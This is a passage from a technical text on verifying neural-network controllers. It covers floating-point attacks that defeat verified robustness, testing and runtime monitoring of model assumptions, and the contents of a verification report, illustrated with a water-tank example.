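Numerical error has produced counterexamples to proofs about real networks. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked image classifiers that the verifier MIPVerify had certified as robust. They adjusted the brightness of each image until the verifier could only just prove that small changes would not alter its classification. They then took the permitted variation closest to being misclassified and added random changes of about 0.0000002 until rounding error changed the classification.

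The attack was tried on 64 images with five ways of computing the same network, and it succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Its success depended heavily on the method of computation. On one set of 32 images, it succeeded on 25 with a fast convolution algorithm and on 6 with another method on the same type of processor. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a slightly larger range of inputs as a safety margin, since nothing guarantees that the margin exceeds the error. They recommend that a verifier's documentation state which implementations its results cover.

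Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behaviour depends on the machine that runs them. One neuron computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. The neuron's output switches the rest of the network between normal and wrong answers, so accuracy is 98.11 per cent at one precision and 0.11 per cent at the other. The researchers tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and all ten missed the hidden behaviour.

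The order of additions can have the same effect, because each intermediate result is rounded. On a graphics processor, one of these networks had an accuracy of 0.11 per cent when it processed images one at a time and 98.11 per cent in batches of ten. The verifiers detected the fault in that network, but all of them missed a harder version.

Both studies involved image classifiers and deliberate attacks, and an ordinary input would rarely fall so close to a decision boundary. Controllers may be more exposed, because a controller that switches at a threshold tends to keep the system near that threshold. Szász and colleagues show that standard interval bounds cover the deployed network if its order of operations is fixed and the verifier follows the same order and rounding rules. Whole-number arithmetic avoids the problem, as do policies made of gates or lookup tables, except where the program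 converts sensor readings into bits.

### Testing and monitoring the assumptions

An engineer can test the model against runs of the real system before anything fails, by recording the level, the pump, the weather and the next level at each step and checking whether the transition formula allows that step. A single rejected step shows that the model or the measurement is wrong. For example, if the drain is blocked, one dry step at level 2 reveals the error, because the level stays at 2 when the model requires it to fall to 1.

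This test depends on measuring the disturbance. Without a rain gauge, the checker has to accept any step that some weather could explain. Rain at level 2 would also leave the level unchanged, so the checker would not detect the blocked drain.

If no step is rejected in a set of independently sampled runs, the earlier confidence bounds for clean samples apply to the share of runs in which the model would fail under the same conditions. A detailed simulator can cover rarer conditions if it doesn't share its equations with the model under test. Both kinds of test should run the compiled policy on its intended hardware, with the precision and batch size used in deployment, or they will miss errors like those Szász and colleagues planted.

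A runtime monitor applies the same check while the system operates. After each step, it tests the measured values against the transition formula. If they violate it, the monitor raises an alarm and starts a fallback, such as switching off the pump. A shield, by contrast, uses the model to evaluate the next action, so its decision can be wrong if the model is wrong. However, if the monitor shares a faulty sensor with the controller, it needs a second sensor to detect the fault.

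A warning can also come too late. With the drain blocked, two wet steps take the tank from level 0 to 2 and then to 3. The first step matches the model because the pump is running and the drain has no effect, so the first mismatch is the overflow itself. A taller tank, with spare levels above those in the invariant, would leave time for the fallback to work.

### What a verification report should state

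A reader can judge the claim "verified safe" only if the report gives the property, the assumptions and the evidence for both. For the careful tank, a short report could read as follows:

| Item | Entry for the careful tank |
|---|---|
| Property and horizon | Never at level 3, for runs of any length |
| Initial states | Level 0 |
| Policy | Pump only at level 0; version number and checksum of the deployed file |
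| Dynamics and disturbances | Pump adds 1 when on; tank drains by 1 when it is off; rain adds 0 or 1 |
| Sensors and timing | Exact readings; levels between readings not covered |
| Arithmetic | Whole numbers, no rounding |
| Method and type of result | Forward images to a fixed point; exact reachable set |
| Certificate | ¬h ∨ ¬l; three queries, with proof logs and the name of the checker |
| Tests of the encoding | All eight transitions compared with the code; faulty policy correctly rejected |
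| Tests of the model | Number of recorded runs, their conditions and any rejected steps |
| Runtime monitor | Checks each step against T using a rain gauge; switches the pump off after a mismatch |
| Changes that require a new check | Any change to the policy, pump, drain, sensor or control interval |
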